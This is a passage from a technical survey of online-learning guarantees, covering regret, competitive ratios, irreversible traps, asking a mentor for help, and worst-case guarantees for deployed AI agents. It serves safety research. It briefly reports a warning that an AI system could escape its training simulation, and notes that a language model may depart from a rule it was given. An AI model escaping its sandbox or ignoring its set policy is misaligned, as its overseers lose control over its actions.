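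That last step needs an assumption, which the proof states as "Consider a solution for which each segment has non-negative regret." Without it, negative regret in a few segments could cancel positive regret in many others. Regret can be negative because the agent can move during a segment and the best fixed policy can't. *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions* notes this possibility when it defines regret.

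A small example shows that such cancelling can happen. Suppose position 1 has the lower cost for one round in a short segment and for 80 rounds in a long one. In each segment, the agent moves from 0 to some small p while position 1 has the lower cost, and then moves back.

| | Cost of a short segment | Cost of a long segment |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at 0 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Agent | 0.5 + 1.5p | 40 − 38p |
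| Planner | 0.5 | 2 |

Over 76 short segments and 3 long ones, the extra cost of 114p in the short segments cancels the saving of 114p in the long ones. The agent's total cost is 158, the same as the cost of staying at 0, so its regret is zero. The planner's cost is 44, so the ratio is about 3.6. However, regret is positive in 76 of the 79 segments, and in the other three the agent's cost is nearly 20 times the planner's.

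A fixed p would not be enough against the adversary in the proof, who could keep repeating whichever kind of segment is worse for the agent. The agent has to raise p after long segments and lower it after short ones. Daniely and Mansour's combination does this if its base algorithm always moves to the lower-cost end and its other algorithm stays at 0, because short segments increase the lead of staying at 0 and long ones reduce it.

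The restriction therefore explains the disagreement. The argument for Theorem 4 works only for agents whose regret is never negative in any segment, and the agents that achieve both goals are not among them. The first two impossibility theorems don't use the restriction, but the positive result doesn't contradict them because it requires lookahead under both measures.

None of the later papers discussed here explains this. Daniely and Mansour mention the earlier work in one sentence, as a study of trade-offs in a certain convex problem. *Beyond Online Balanced Descent* (Goel, Lin and colleagues, 2019) treats the impossibility as established and cites Daniely and Mansour for it, but their paper proves the opposite. The description fits the paper by Andrew and colleagues.

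### Later results

Goel and colleagues looked for an exception to the supposed impossibility. They assume that each cost function is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount m, and that a move costs half the square of its distance. Their algorithm minimizes the current cost plus a weighted movement cost, and it may add a term that favours points near the one where the current cost is lowest. For m = 0.1, the best possible ratio is about 3.7, and one setting of the algorithm achieves it. Another setting combines low regret with a higher ratio of 10.75. Goel and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could have both low regret and a ratio of the best possible order.

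*Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026) gives a general method for convex costs on a bounded set of positions. It adapts Daniely and Mansour's approach to handle costs with no known upper limit. Since the agent has lookahead, it can compare the costs the two algorithms will incur in the current round. If they differ by at least 2D, where D is the width of the set, the agent takes the position of the algorithm with the lower cost. Otherwise it takes a weighted average of their positions, with weights based on past results. When the cost of a move equals its distance, the agent's total cost is at most 2D more than the first algorithm's and at most 16D√(T log T) + 6D more than the second's.

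With squared moving costs, the first algorithm can be the one by Goel and colleagues with the best possible ratio. The combined algorithm then keeps the ratio of 3.7 in the example and has regret of order √(T log T). This answers their open question for bounded sets.

When moves cost their distance, the first algorithm can simply move to the cheapest point each time, ignoring the cost of moving. If each cost rises by at least s for every unit of distance from its cheapest point, this algorithm has a ratio of 2/s, or 1 if s is above 2. For example, the firm that moved every day to the cheaper of two depots paid 10 to avoid a cost of 1, so s was 0.1 and its ratio was 20. For s of at least 1, no deterministic algorithm has a better ratio.

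The costs in Theorem 4 have s = 1/2, so Zhang and colleagues' result applies to them without any translation between models. It gives both a competitive ratio of 4 and regret of order √(T log T), which contradicts Theorem 4. In their review of earlier work, they cite both sides as research on combining the two criteria but don't mention the conflict.

The regret bound is useful only over many rounds. For these costs, it is about 63,000 over a million rounds, or 0.06 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, it is about 5,200, which is more than the 5,000 the agent would lose at the maximum of 0.5 per round.

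### Choosing a benchmark

An agent that sees current costs before acting can have both guarantees, and having both is useful because either can be the stricter one. The two examples here use a million rounds and the costs from Theorem 4, and leave out the small constant. If the planner's cost is 100,000 and the best fixed position's cost is 120,000, the ratio of 4 limits the agent's cost to 400,000, while the regret bound limits it to about 183,000. If the planner's cost is 10,000 and the best fixed position's cost is 240,000, the regret bound limits the agent's cost to about 303,000, while the ratio limits it to 40,000.

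Regret is more informative than the competitive ratio for an agent without lookahead, and safer when costs come from a rating scale without a natural zero.

Low regret means little, however, if every fixed policy is bad. *Best of Both Worlds Guarantees for Smoothed Online Quadratic Optimization* (Bhuyan, Mukherjee and Wierman, 2023) studies targets that drift at random, with squared costs for missing the target and for moving. Over T rounds, the cost of the best fixed position in hindsight grows like T², while the best online policy's cost grows like T. In one dimension, with random steps of variance 1 and equal weights on the two costs, the totals after 1,000 rounds are about 83,000 and 309. An agent could therefore incur 200 times the best online policy's cost and still have negative regret.

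A good ratio doesn't guarantee good results under drift either. Bhuyan and colleagues show that in two or more dimensions, the algorithm with the best possible ratio usually falls behind the best online policy by an amount proportional to T. Its level of caution is set for the direction in which costs are flattest, so it is badly tuned for the others. Bhuyan and colleagues compare against the best online policy when targets drift at random and keep the ratio for adversarial targets, where the difference from OPT cannot be bounded.

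The combined guarantees also require more information than a single regret bound might. To update the lead, the agent has to know the loss each of the two algorithms would have had, including the one it didn't follow. The calculation assumes that each algorithm's loss would have been the same whichever one the agent followed, so the lead would be unreliable at the loading dock, where the neighbour copies the agent.

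Both guarantees weaken as D, the maximum cost of a move, grows. Raising D from 1 to 100 increases Zhang and colleagues' allowance relative to the second algorithm from about 0.06 to about 6 per round over a million rounds. If some move has no finite cost, neither guarantee limits anything.

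## What survives when a mistake cannot be undone

Suppose an agent must walk through one of two doors, which then locks behind it. Every later step costs 1 in one room and 0 in the other. The agent cannot observe anything beforehand that would distinguish the doors.

If the agent is deterministic, the adversary can predict its choice and put the higher-cost room behind that door. Over T steps, the agent's cost is T and the planner's is zero. The competitive ratio is unbounded because the agent's cost grows with T, while any multiple of the planner's cost plus a fixed constant does not. Tossing a coin reduces the expected cost to T/2 against an oblivious adversary. No other randomization does better, since the agent always chooses one of the two doors with probability at least one half, and the adversary can put the higher-cost room there.

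As in Arora and colleagues' example of an unlucky first move, the agent's policy regret is T but its ordinary regret is zero. If the doors did not lock, the agent could take a loss of 1, discover its mistake and move to the other room.

Irrevocable commitments do not always have this effect. Buying skis is also irrevocable, but the skier knows it costs only B. If the total cost of the expensive room were at most 10, the agent would do at most 10 worse than the planner, and the additive constant could cover the difference. The skier can also learn how long the season lasts while renting, whereas the agent learns nothing by waiting outside the doors.

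A forecast helps with the doors only on average. If it picks the free room 99% of the time, an agent that follows it loses T/100 on average, but still loses T when the forecast is wrong. The cap in ski rental works because a skier who has trusted a bad forecast can buy later. Once the door locks, the agent can do nothing to limit its loss.

### How ordinary guarantees exclude traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version of this example with rewards and calls the bad room a *trap*. The formal definition depends on how much a mistake matters in the long run. Suppose each round's reward has γ times the weight of the previous round's, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.999, missing ten rounds of reward lowers the total by at most about 0.01. As γ approaches 1, this loss goes to zero, but the loss from entering a trap does not. An action is safe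 if any loss it causes goes to zero in this limit.

Most learning algorithms with regret guarantees work by trying every kind of behaviour. As Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out, this is acceptable only if no mistake is catastrophic, and theorists usually ensure this with one of three assumptions:

- The agent's actions do not affect later inputs. In the standard analysis of multiplicative weights, for example, tomorrow's costs do not depend on today's choice.
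- The agent can recover from any action. In a metrical task system, every state is a finite distance from every other.
- The environment resets at regular intervals, so a wrong door costs the agent one episode at most.

Some definitions of regret allow for traps but don't count the lasting loss they cause. Kosoy describes one that compares the agent, in each episode, with a policy that makes the same choices in all earlier episodes and the best possible choices in the current one. Once the agent is in the expensive room, being there adds no further regret, because the comparison policy is in that room too.

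Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind, in sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. Suppose an agent has two actions, one of which leads to a trap, and chooses between them at random in 1% of rounds. Even if it otherwise always takes the safe action, it has a 0.5% chance of entering the trap in each round and less than a 1% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds.

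### Competing only with safe policies

One response is to compare the agent with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, instead of the best policy overall. *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, traces this line of work to Paul Christiano. In Christiano's approach, a judge examines records of behaviour, including invented ones, and labels some of them catastrophic. Before the agent acts in the real world, a second program searches for situations in which the agent would fail. Each failure becomes a training example, and the search repeats until it finds no more.

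An exhaustive search would make this reliable but take exponentially long, so in practice the protection depends on how well the second program searches. The approach also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens. With the two doors, no policy does, because each choice is wrong in one of the two possible worlds. If the agent could also stay outside at a cost of 1/2 per step, that would be the only safe policy and therefore the comparator. An agent that stayed outside would have no regret, although it would incur a total cost of T/2 and the all-knowing planner would incur none.

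*Online Learning 2* turns the search into a bandit problem. During an exploration phase, the learner tries policies in simulation or under human review, where catastrophic choices do no harm. It then picks one policy to deploy. To compute a policy's payoff, divide its risk of catastrophe by τ, a very small risk tolerance, and subtract the result from its reward.

Testing on random situations is slow because dangerous ones are rare. If one situation in a million is dangerous, a million random tests have only a 63% chance of including one. The learner therefore tests partly on situations it guesses to be dangerous. If its guesses make dangerous situations one in a hundred, a hundred tests have the same 63% chance. The number of tests needed then depends on how good the guesses are rather than on τ.

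For every policy under consideration, the guess must give every dangerous situation at least a known fraction of its true weight. The post acknowledges that this may be very hard. It also warns that if an AI system could escape from its training simulation, the failures in the exploration phase would be real.

The learner can also explore throughout, not just at the start. At each step, it can either carry out a decision or have someone check the decision without carrying it out. If the learner has suitable overestimates of how often to check, and one of its options carries no risk, it can keep both its regret and the number of checks to order T^(5/6) over T steps. For a million steps, that is about 100,000 checks, ignoring constants.

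### Delegating to a mentor

Kosoy instead gives the agent a *mentor* (an "advisor" in the paper) during deployment. In each round, the agent can act or delegate. If it delegates, the mentor acts, and the agent sees the action and its result. The mentor only has to meet two conditions. It must never take an action that leads to a trap, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε. Kosoy calls such a mentor *ε-sane*.

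The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor's behaviour. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds, then draws again. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it usually delegates to the mentor.

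In the two-door example, the agent considers two hypotheses, that the left door leads to the trap or that the right door does. Either door could therefore be one that a sane mentor would never take, so the agent delegates. The mentor walks through the left door, which rules out the hypothesis that it leads to the trap, so the agent needs to delegate only once.

Let t = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the agent. Kosoy proves that regret is of order t^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order t^(1/4). When t is a million, t^(3/4) is about 32,000 and t^(1/4) is about 32. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy for the true environment, so the agent can outperform its mentor. For example, suppose the agent can pull any of ten levers, none of which does lasting harm. A mentor that pulls levers at random is then sane for any ε below 1/10, and the agent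 can learn from the rewards which lever is best.

However, the bound can be too loose to be useful even over long horizons. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and nonfatal errors that each lose about one round's reward, the bound stays above the largest possible regret until the horizon reaches about 55 million rounds, even if an unspecified constant in the bound equals 1. The bound also holds only if the true environment is on the agent's list of hypotheses.

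### An objection about the mentor

An earlier version of the method, in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a mentor who knew both the environment and the reward, while the agent knew neither. This mentor favoured better actions but had some chance of taking any action. Tom Everitt, a researcher at DeepMind, asked whether such a mentor would sometimes fall into the trap.

If the mentor has a fixed chance p of entering a trap, the expected loss over t rounds is of order pt, which ruins the regret bound. But the theorem is about a mentor who becomes more careful as the horizon grows. If the chance of entering a trap is 1/√t, the expected loss is only of order √t. Over a million rounds, a fixed chance of 1% leads to an expected loss of about 10,000, and a chance of 1/√t to about 1,000. This answers the mathematical objection, but it requires the mentor to become more reliable as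 more depends on each decision.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* dropped the requirement that the mentor's most likely action be the optimal one, and let the agent see its own rewards. In the 2019 paper, a sane mentor has no chance of entering a trap, so Everitt's objection no longer applies to the theorem, though it still applies to real mentors. If the agent delegates 32 times in a million rounds, and the mentor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a trap each time, the agent has about a 3% chance of ending up in one. The expected loss could be about 32,000, as much as the regret bound without its constants.

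### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell start from the probability of avoiding catastrophe, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who says what to do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. Multiplying these payoffs over all T steps gives the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The multiplication doesn't assume that the risks are independent, because each payoff is already conditional on no earlier catastrophe.

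Summing payoffs would be misleading when a mistake cannot be undone. If an agent runs for T steps and risks a fatal mistake with probability 1/√T at each one, its average risk goes to zero as T grows, which would satisfy an ordinary regret bound. But over 10,000 steps the risk is 1% per step, and the agent's chance of surviving them all is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

The comparator is the mentor, who may make mistakes. If S is the agent's chance of survival and M is the mentor's on the same inputs, the agent's regret is

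R = ln M − ln S, so S = M · e^(−R).

If R is 0.05, the agent's chance of survival is about 95% of the mentor's. As R approaches zero, S/M approaches 1. A guarantee that regret vanishes therefore also guarantees a competitive ratio near 1, defined as it is for rewards but with the mentor replacing the all-knowing planner. If the expected regret is at most r, the expected value of S/M is at least e^(−r), so the result also holds on average.

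Using logarithms makes the requirement stricter than a limit on M − S. If the mentor survives with probability 1% and the agent with probability 0.01%, M − S is less than 0.01, but R is 4.6. To keep the logarithm of M finite, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe at any step never falls below some positive number.

The agent never observes the payoffs, since in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To make those answers useful in new situations, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that the mentor's advice for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. If the mentor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless, the same is probably true of a 3.1 mm spot. Formally, using the advice for input x′ on input x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe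 by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some number L.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

Even with local generalization and a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, an agent can't always learn to be safe from a small number of questions. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other has a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section and zero at the edges. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the others, so it is wrong half the time in every section where it has never asked the mentor.

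Suppose L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. There are about 31,600 sections, and the agent has no information about at least 97% of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of about 8 in a million, but the agent takes nearly half a million of them, so its overall chance of survival is about 2%, while the mentor's is 100%.

If there were one section for every step, the risk in each would be so small that total regret would stay near 1/8, and if there were too few, the agent could ask about all of them. With a number in between, regret grows at least in proportion to L · √(T/(Q + 1)), where Q is the expected number of questions. If the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero, its worst-case chance of survival does too.

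### When the mentor is learnable

This construction needs a mentor whose policy could follow any pattern across the sections. Plaut and colleagues prove a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn if there were no catastrophes. The class must meet a stricter condition if an adversary chooses each input exactly than if the adversary can only choose a probability distribution that isn't too concentrated on a few inputs.

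The algorithm runs a form of multiplicative weights, with the possible mentor policies as experts. It asks the mentor at random times and updates the weights from the answers. In each round, the agent uses the weights to pick a candidate action. It then finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor recommended that action, searching only the inputs it asked about because they were unfamiliar. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it takes the action.

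The weights limit how many times the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance check limits the harm each time. Suppose each input is a single number and the agent runs for a million steps. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the agent differs from the mentor about 100 times, and each difference adds a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000. Total regret is at most about 0.01, so the agent's chance of survival is at least about 99% of the mentor's.

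For inputs with n dimensions, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), both up to a logarithm. Total regret can fall as T grows, even though a longer run has more chances to go wrong, because the agent knows T in advance and is more careful on longer runs. With one-dimensional inputs, it asks about any input more than 0.01 from a relevant earlier question when T is 1,000, and any input more than 0.0001 away when T is a million.

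### When actions change what comes next

This result still uses the inputs the agent encountered to evaluate the mentor, as ordinary regret does. Going through the wrong door therefore counts against the agent only if the payoff for that choice includes the risk of catastrophe. The model also measures only survival, not how well the agent performs its task.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where actions determine later states and some states are impossible to leave. Regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when the two run separately from the same starting state. If there are two doors, Heaven and Hell, worth 1 and 0 per step, and the mentor enters Heaven while the agent enters Hell, regret is T − 1. As with policy regret, the comparator's rewards come from the history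 its own actions would have produced.

The proof has three stages. The first takes an ordinary learning algorithm that is given the correct action after every step, and shows that it still works, with more regret, when given the correct action only at random times. The second adds a rule to ask about unfamiliar states, and shows that the resulting agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. The third shows that the same agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

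That last conclusion may be surprising, because an agent can be safe but useless. It follows because the algorithm is never given the probabilities of catastrophe, so its guarantee holds for every permitted set of them. The proof can therefore define catastrophe as ending up in different states from the mentor. If the agent's actions over the whole run add up to a 3% chance of leaving the mentor's path, the loss is at most 3% of T, even if leaving the path forfeits all later reward. This argument requires local generalization for how actions lead to new states, but the final theorem doesn't require it for rewards.

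Over T steps with n-dimensional states, the regret of Plaut and colleagues' agent and the number of questions it asks are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), with an extra logarithmic factor for regret. For a million steps and one-dimensional states, each is about 32,000. Kosoy's agent also has regret of about 32,000 over a million rounds but delegates only about 32 times, because it has a finite list of hypotheses to eliminate. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, so their agent may never see the same state twice. It needs more help and is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible policy.

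### How good is the mentor?

A ratio near 1 is worth little if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. An agent that matches this mentor has zero regret but will almost certainly cause a catastrophe within 10,000 steps. To have a 99% chance of surviving that long, the mentor's risk per step must be at most about 1 in a million.

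Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If there is no such mentor, they write, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether."

Asking a mentor also helps only if the mentor knows something the agent doesn't. If the mentor can't tell the two doors apart either and tosses a coin, both the mentor and an agent who follows the mentor's advice survive half the time. The agent's ratio is then 1 against the mentor and 1/2 against the all-knowing planner. A surgeon supervising a surgical robot is a better mentor, because the surgeon has learned which actions are dangerous from medical training and past operations, including irreversible mistakes made before the robot arrived.

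### What does asking cost?

Both asking-for-help theorems count questions separately from regret, so an agent can have almost no regret and still need a lot of supervision. The table gives the approximate number of questions in a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column shows how long a run must be before the later algorithm asks on only 1% of steps.

| Dimensions of the input | Plaut, Zhu and Russell | Extension to irreversible dynamics | Steps needed for 1% |
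|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks on more than half of all steps in either case. The theorems guarantee that it eventually becomes self-sufficient, but not within a realistic period. If each answer took a person 15 minutes, as in the earlier example of the failed software test, even 32,000 questions would take 8,000 hours.

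The problem arises because the agent has to ask questions across the whole space of inputs. Plaut and colleagues suggest that examples collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions. An agent that knew which of its actions were reversible could also ask only about the irreversible ones.

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) directly studies the cost of asking for help. Its agent uses a language model to classify a series of queries, and for each one it either calls a costly expert or guesses without finding out whether the guess was right. The agent's regret is measured against an oracle that has information the agent lacks. But each query is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so a wrong label can't affect later queries and the setting has no traps.

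### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations has to recognize them. The algorithms need to measure the distance from the current input to earlier ones, though they don't need to know L or describe what makes two inputs similar. That distance must reflect risk. If the danger of an X-ray spot jumped at exactly 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot would not really be similar to a 3 mm one, even though they are nearly the same size.

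Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. Even a detector that misses only 1 in 1,000 unfamiliar inputs would leave an agent acting alone on 100 out of 100,000. If each of those actions had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent would have about a 37% chance of avoiding one. A better algorithm couldn't simply drop the requirement of local generalization, because the first of the two papers proves that without it, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's policy is learnable.

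Some dangers come with a warning. Plaut and colleagues mention a person who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning. An agent that learned from such experiences might need a mentor less often, or not at all. Their model doesn't include this kind of learning, and the learning would not help with the two doors, because the agent's first bad experience comes after the door has locked.

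## Can a worst-case guarantee be written for a deployed AI agent?

The guarantees described so far all start from a complete mathematical description of the problem, so a guarantee for a deployed AI agent needs one too. Suppose a company's agent maintains an old software system. The agent can keep patching the system for 1,000 a day or migrate once to a new one for 30,000, and nobody knows how long the company will need the software. The table lists what a guarantee has to specify and gives the entries for this example.

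| Item | Entry for the migration example |
|---|---|
| Actions | Each morning, patch the old system or migrate |
| Costs | 1,000 per day of patching, 30,000 for migrating, nothing afterwards |
| Allowed futures | The need for the software can end on any day, without warning |
| Comparator | A planner who knows how many days the need will last |
| Additive constant | Zero |
| Reactions of the environment | None: prices and the length of the need don't depend on the agent |
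| What makes the agent follow the policy | A separate program counts the days and starts the migration |

This is ski rental with B = 30, so the agent should patch for 29 days and migrate on day 30 if the company still needs the software. In the worst case, the need ends that day. The agent has then paid 59,000 and the planner 30,000, a ratio of 59/30, or about 1.97.

Even entries that look like technicalities, such as the additive constant, can change the guarantee. If the constant were 29,000 instead of zero, an agent that always migrates on the first morning would have a ratio of 1, because its cost of 30,000 never exceeds OPT + 29,000. The last entry has no counterpart in textbook problems because the algorithm there is the agent, whereas a language model that has read the rule may still do something else on day 30.

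### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose first that a migration can fail, and that a failed attempt still costs 30,000. If the agent tries again at once and succeeds, it has paid 89,000 by day 30. A planner that knew the need would end that day would have patched throughout for 30,000, so the ratio is almost 3. The agent does better if it waits another 30 days after each failure, because it then never spends more than 2,000 per day on average, twice the cost of patching. The planner can't migrate more cheaply either, because it has to pay for the same failed attempts. The ratio is therefore at most 2, however many attempts fail.

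This repair assumes that the number of failures doesn't depend on when the agent tries. If the supplier withdraws the new system while the agent is waiting, the agent must keep patching, whereas the planner migrated on day 1. An agent that knows the offer will end after day 20 should migrate on day 20, which gives a ratio of 49/20, or 2.45. If the offer can end without notice, migrating on day 1 is the only deterministic rule with a finite ratio, and its ratio is 30.

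Suppose the migration destroys customer records. The cost function doesn't include them, so the ratio is still 1.97. If the company knows this will happen and values the records at 20,000, it can raise the cost of migrating to 50,000. The agent should then wait until day 50, and the ratio is 99/50, or 1.98. But if the migration only might destroy records, and the company can't bound the loss, no deterministic rule has a finite ratio. An agent that migrates risks an unlimited loss that the planner would have avoided by patching, and an agent that never migrates may have to patch forever. Adding a cost term can't solve this problem, but giving the agent a new action can. If a backup costs 5,000 and makes the records fully recoverable, migrating safely costs 35,000 and the ratio is 69/35, or about 1.97.

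Changes in the price of patching do little harm if the agent doesn't cause them. If the agent sees each morning's price, it can count money instead of days and migrate when the next patch would bring its total spending on patches to 30,000 or more. It then always pays less than twice what the planner pays.

The guarantee means much less if the price depends on what the agent does. Suppose a contractor does the patching and cuts the price to 100 a day for any customer who asks another supplier for a quote. An agent that never asks pays 59,000 over 100 days, but the ratio is still 1.97 because the planner faces the same high prices. Asking on the first day and then patching throughout would have cost 10,000. If the company knows how the contractor sets prices, it can add asking for a quote to the list of actions and calculate the planner's cost using the prices that the planner's own actions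 would produce, as policy regret does. If the contractor can react in any way, no useful guarantee of that kind exists.

### Scheduling requests to a language model

*Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* (Chen, Ye and Zhou, 2025) studies a narrower problem for which all the entries can be filled in. Many requests are waiting for a server that runs a language model. The server generates each answer one token, or piece of text, at a time, and every token takes up memory until the answer is complete. The scheduler has the length of each prompt but not of its answer. A forecast gives the shortest and longest possible answer lengths, and an adversary picks the actual length within that range. The cost is the sum of the requests' finishing times, and the comparator is a scheduler that has all the lengths in advance and starts with the shortest.

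A cautious scheduler reserves enough memory for the longest possible answers. In one example, five requests each have a prompt of one token and an answer of one to four tokens, and the memory holds ten tokens. The cautious scheduler reserves five tokens per request, so it runs only two requests at a time. If every answer is one token long, the requests finish at times 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, for a total completion time of 9. The comparator is given the answer lengths in advance, so it reserves only two tokens per request and runs all five together, for a total of 5.

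Chen and colleagues' alternative first assumes that every answer will be as short as possible, and runs as many requests as would then fit. If memory is about to overflow, it cancels some requests, starting with those that have the lowest known minimum length. It returns them to the queue and discards their partial answers, but records how many tokens each had produced and uses that count as the request's new minimum. Requests that have proved to be long therefore run later.

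If answers can have from 1 to 100 tokens and prompts take up almost no memory, the cautious scheduler's total can be about 100 times the comparator's, because it may run only a hundredth as many requests at once. Chen and colleagues prove that when memory is large, the adaptive scheduler's total is at most about 5.2 times the comparator's (the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100). They also prove that no scheduler can achieve a better ratio in the limit of large memory without knowing the answer lengths. In simulations based on a real dataset, the adaptive scheduler often came close to the comparator.

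The scheduling problem suits competitive analysis because the loss from a wrong decision is limited and known. Cancelling a request wastes only the tokens generated so far. The model generates the same answer after a restart, so the scheduler's choices don't change the answers' lengths. The theorem still needs simplifying assumptions, such as that all prompts have equal length and are waiting at the start. It also covers only how quickly the answers arrive, not whether they are correct.

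### Several agents, several planners

When a company runs more than one agent, it must decide whether to compare them with a single planner for the whole group. *Competitive Algorithms for Multi-Agent Ski-Rental Problems* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of researchers at an institute who all use the same writing service. Suppose ten researchers can each pay 1 a month or buy a permanent licence for 10, and a licence that covers all of them costs 60. After three months, five of them stop using the service, having paid 15 between them. The other five must decide when to buy their own licences.

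Three comparators are possible:

- The overall planner knew everything from the start and could have bought the group licence in the first month.
- The state-dependent planner accepts the 15 already spent and makes the best choices for those who remain.
- The individually rational planner minimizes one researcher's cost, given that the others look after their own interests.

In the worst case, the remaining five all stop using the service in the month they buy. The table shows the resulting ratios.

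| Month of purchase | Overall planner | State-dependent planner | Individually rational planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 105/60 = 1.75 | 105/60 = 1.75 | 18/9 = 2 |
| 10 | 110/60 = 1.83 | 110/65 = 1.69 | 19/10 = 1.9 |

Buying in month 9 is best by the first measure, and buying in month 10 is best by the other two. The institute's choice of planner for comparison changes which policy is best, even though it doesn't change the researchers' bills. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with randomly drawn periods of use, the deterministic policy designed for the state-dependent planner performed best on average. That is a reason to prefer this policy in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show which planner an institute should compare itself with.

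### Handing a task to a stronger model

Some decisions by AI agents resemble ski rental but lack a fixed purchase price. An agent may start a task with a cheap model and later switch permanently to a stronger, more expensive one. Switching too late wastes calls to the cheap model, and switching too early wastes money on the strong one. If the strong model could always finish for a known price, the agent could keep its competitive ratio below 2 by using the cheap model until it had spent about that much and then switching.

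Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-SWITCH*, instead use past runs to learn when to switch from a cheap model to a strong one. They run both models on each training task from start to finish. Where the cheap model fails and the strong one succeeds, a third model marks a range of steps in the failed run at which a handoff would probably have helped. They use these ranges to fit a score that rises with warning signs such as repeated or invalid actions. The agent switches when the score passes a threshold, which they choose to maximize the success rate within an average budget.

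In one test on 274 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the agent solved 159, compared with 137 for an agent that always switched to the larger model after 16 actions. Their average model use, with each call weighted by the model's size, was almost equal. One task was to put a clean ladle on a table. The smaller model kept picking the ladle up and putting it down without washing it, until the larger model took over after nine actions and finished in six more. On a data-analysis benchmark, the method solved 49 of 67 tasks, against 45 for each of the three other switching methods, but that difference could be due to chance.

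The result is an average for tasks like those in training. It would be hard to turn it into a competitive ratio, because switching to the strong model doesn't guarantee that the task gets finished. In a smaller test on 134 household tasks, the strong model solved only 68 even when it started from scratch. The timing of the handoff also affects what the strong model inherits. On 34 failed runs, it rescued 21 tasks when it took over at the marked step, 23 when it took over three steps earlier and 18 three steps later. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that the marked step was the best time. Lei and Huang say that their score is not a causal estimate of the chance of rescue.

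### Errors that stay hidden

An agent working through a long chain of steps may not know that it has already gone wrong, whereas in ski rental the agent always knows how much it has spent. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, study an extreme case in which an agent walks down a tree, turning left or right at each of n steps. Each time the agent consults a language model, the model is more likely to suggest the correct turn than the wrong one, by a margin γ. The agent can consult the model as often as it likes before each turn, but it can never go back. After a wrong turn, the model's suggestions look just as they would on the correct path, so the agent can't detect the mistake.

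To reach the right end of the tree with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent needs on average at least

(n / 4γ²) · ln(n / 8δ)

model calls. For 100 steps and a 10% chance of failure, this is about 480 calls if each suggestion is right 75% of the time, and about 3,000 if it is right 60% of the time. The number of calls per step grows with the logarithm of n. Compared with a planner who needs one call per step, no fixed ratio therefore holds for tasks of every length.

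Checking each step before committing to it removes this growth. With a perfect checker that costs as much as one model call, the same 100 steps cost about 270 calls on average in the first case and 330 in the second, and the agent never takes a wrong turn. If the agent can also go back, it can check less often. Checking after every k steps, and returning to the last correct point if something is wrong, has an expected cost of

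(n/k) · (k + v) / (1 − ε)^k,

where v is the cost of a check and ε is the chance of an error at each step. A larger k saves on checks but means repeating more work after an error.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with an error rate of about 5% per step. Without checks, the model got 51 of 100 chains right. With a check after every four steps, it failed on 1 of another 100. This took the equivalent of 25.2 model calls on average, which matched a forecast made before the test. Checking was unusually easy in this test because a separate program could reduce several steps to a single formula. The guarantees also depend on knowing the error rates, but in the experiments the rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, so a single average doesn't describe the errors well.

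### Does the agent follow its own policy?

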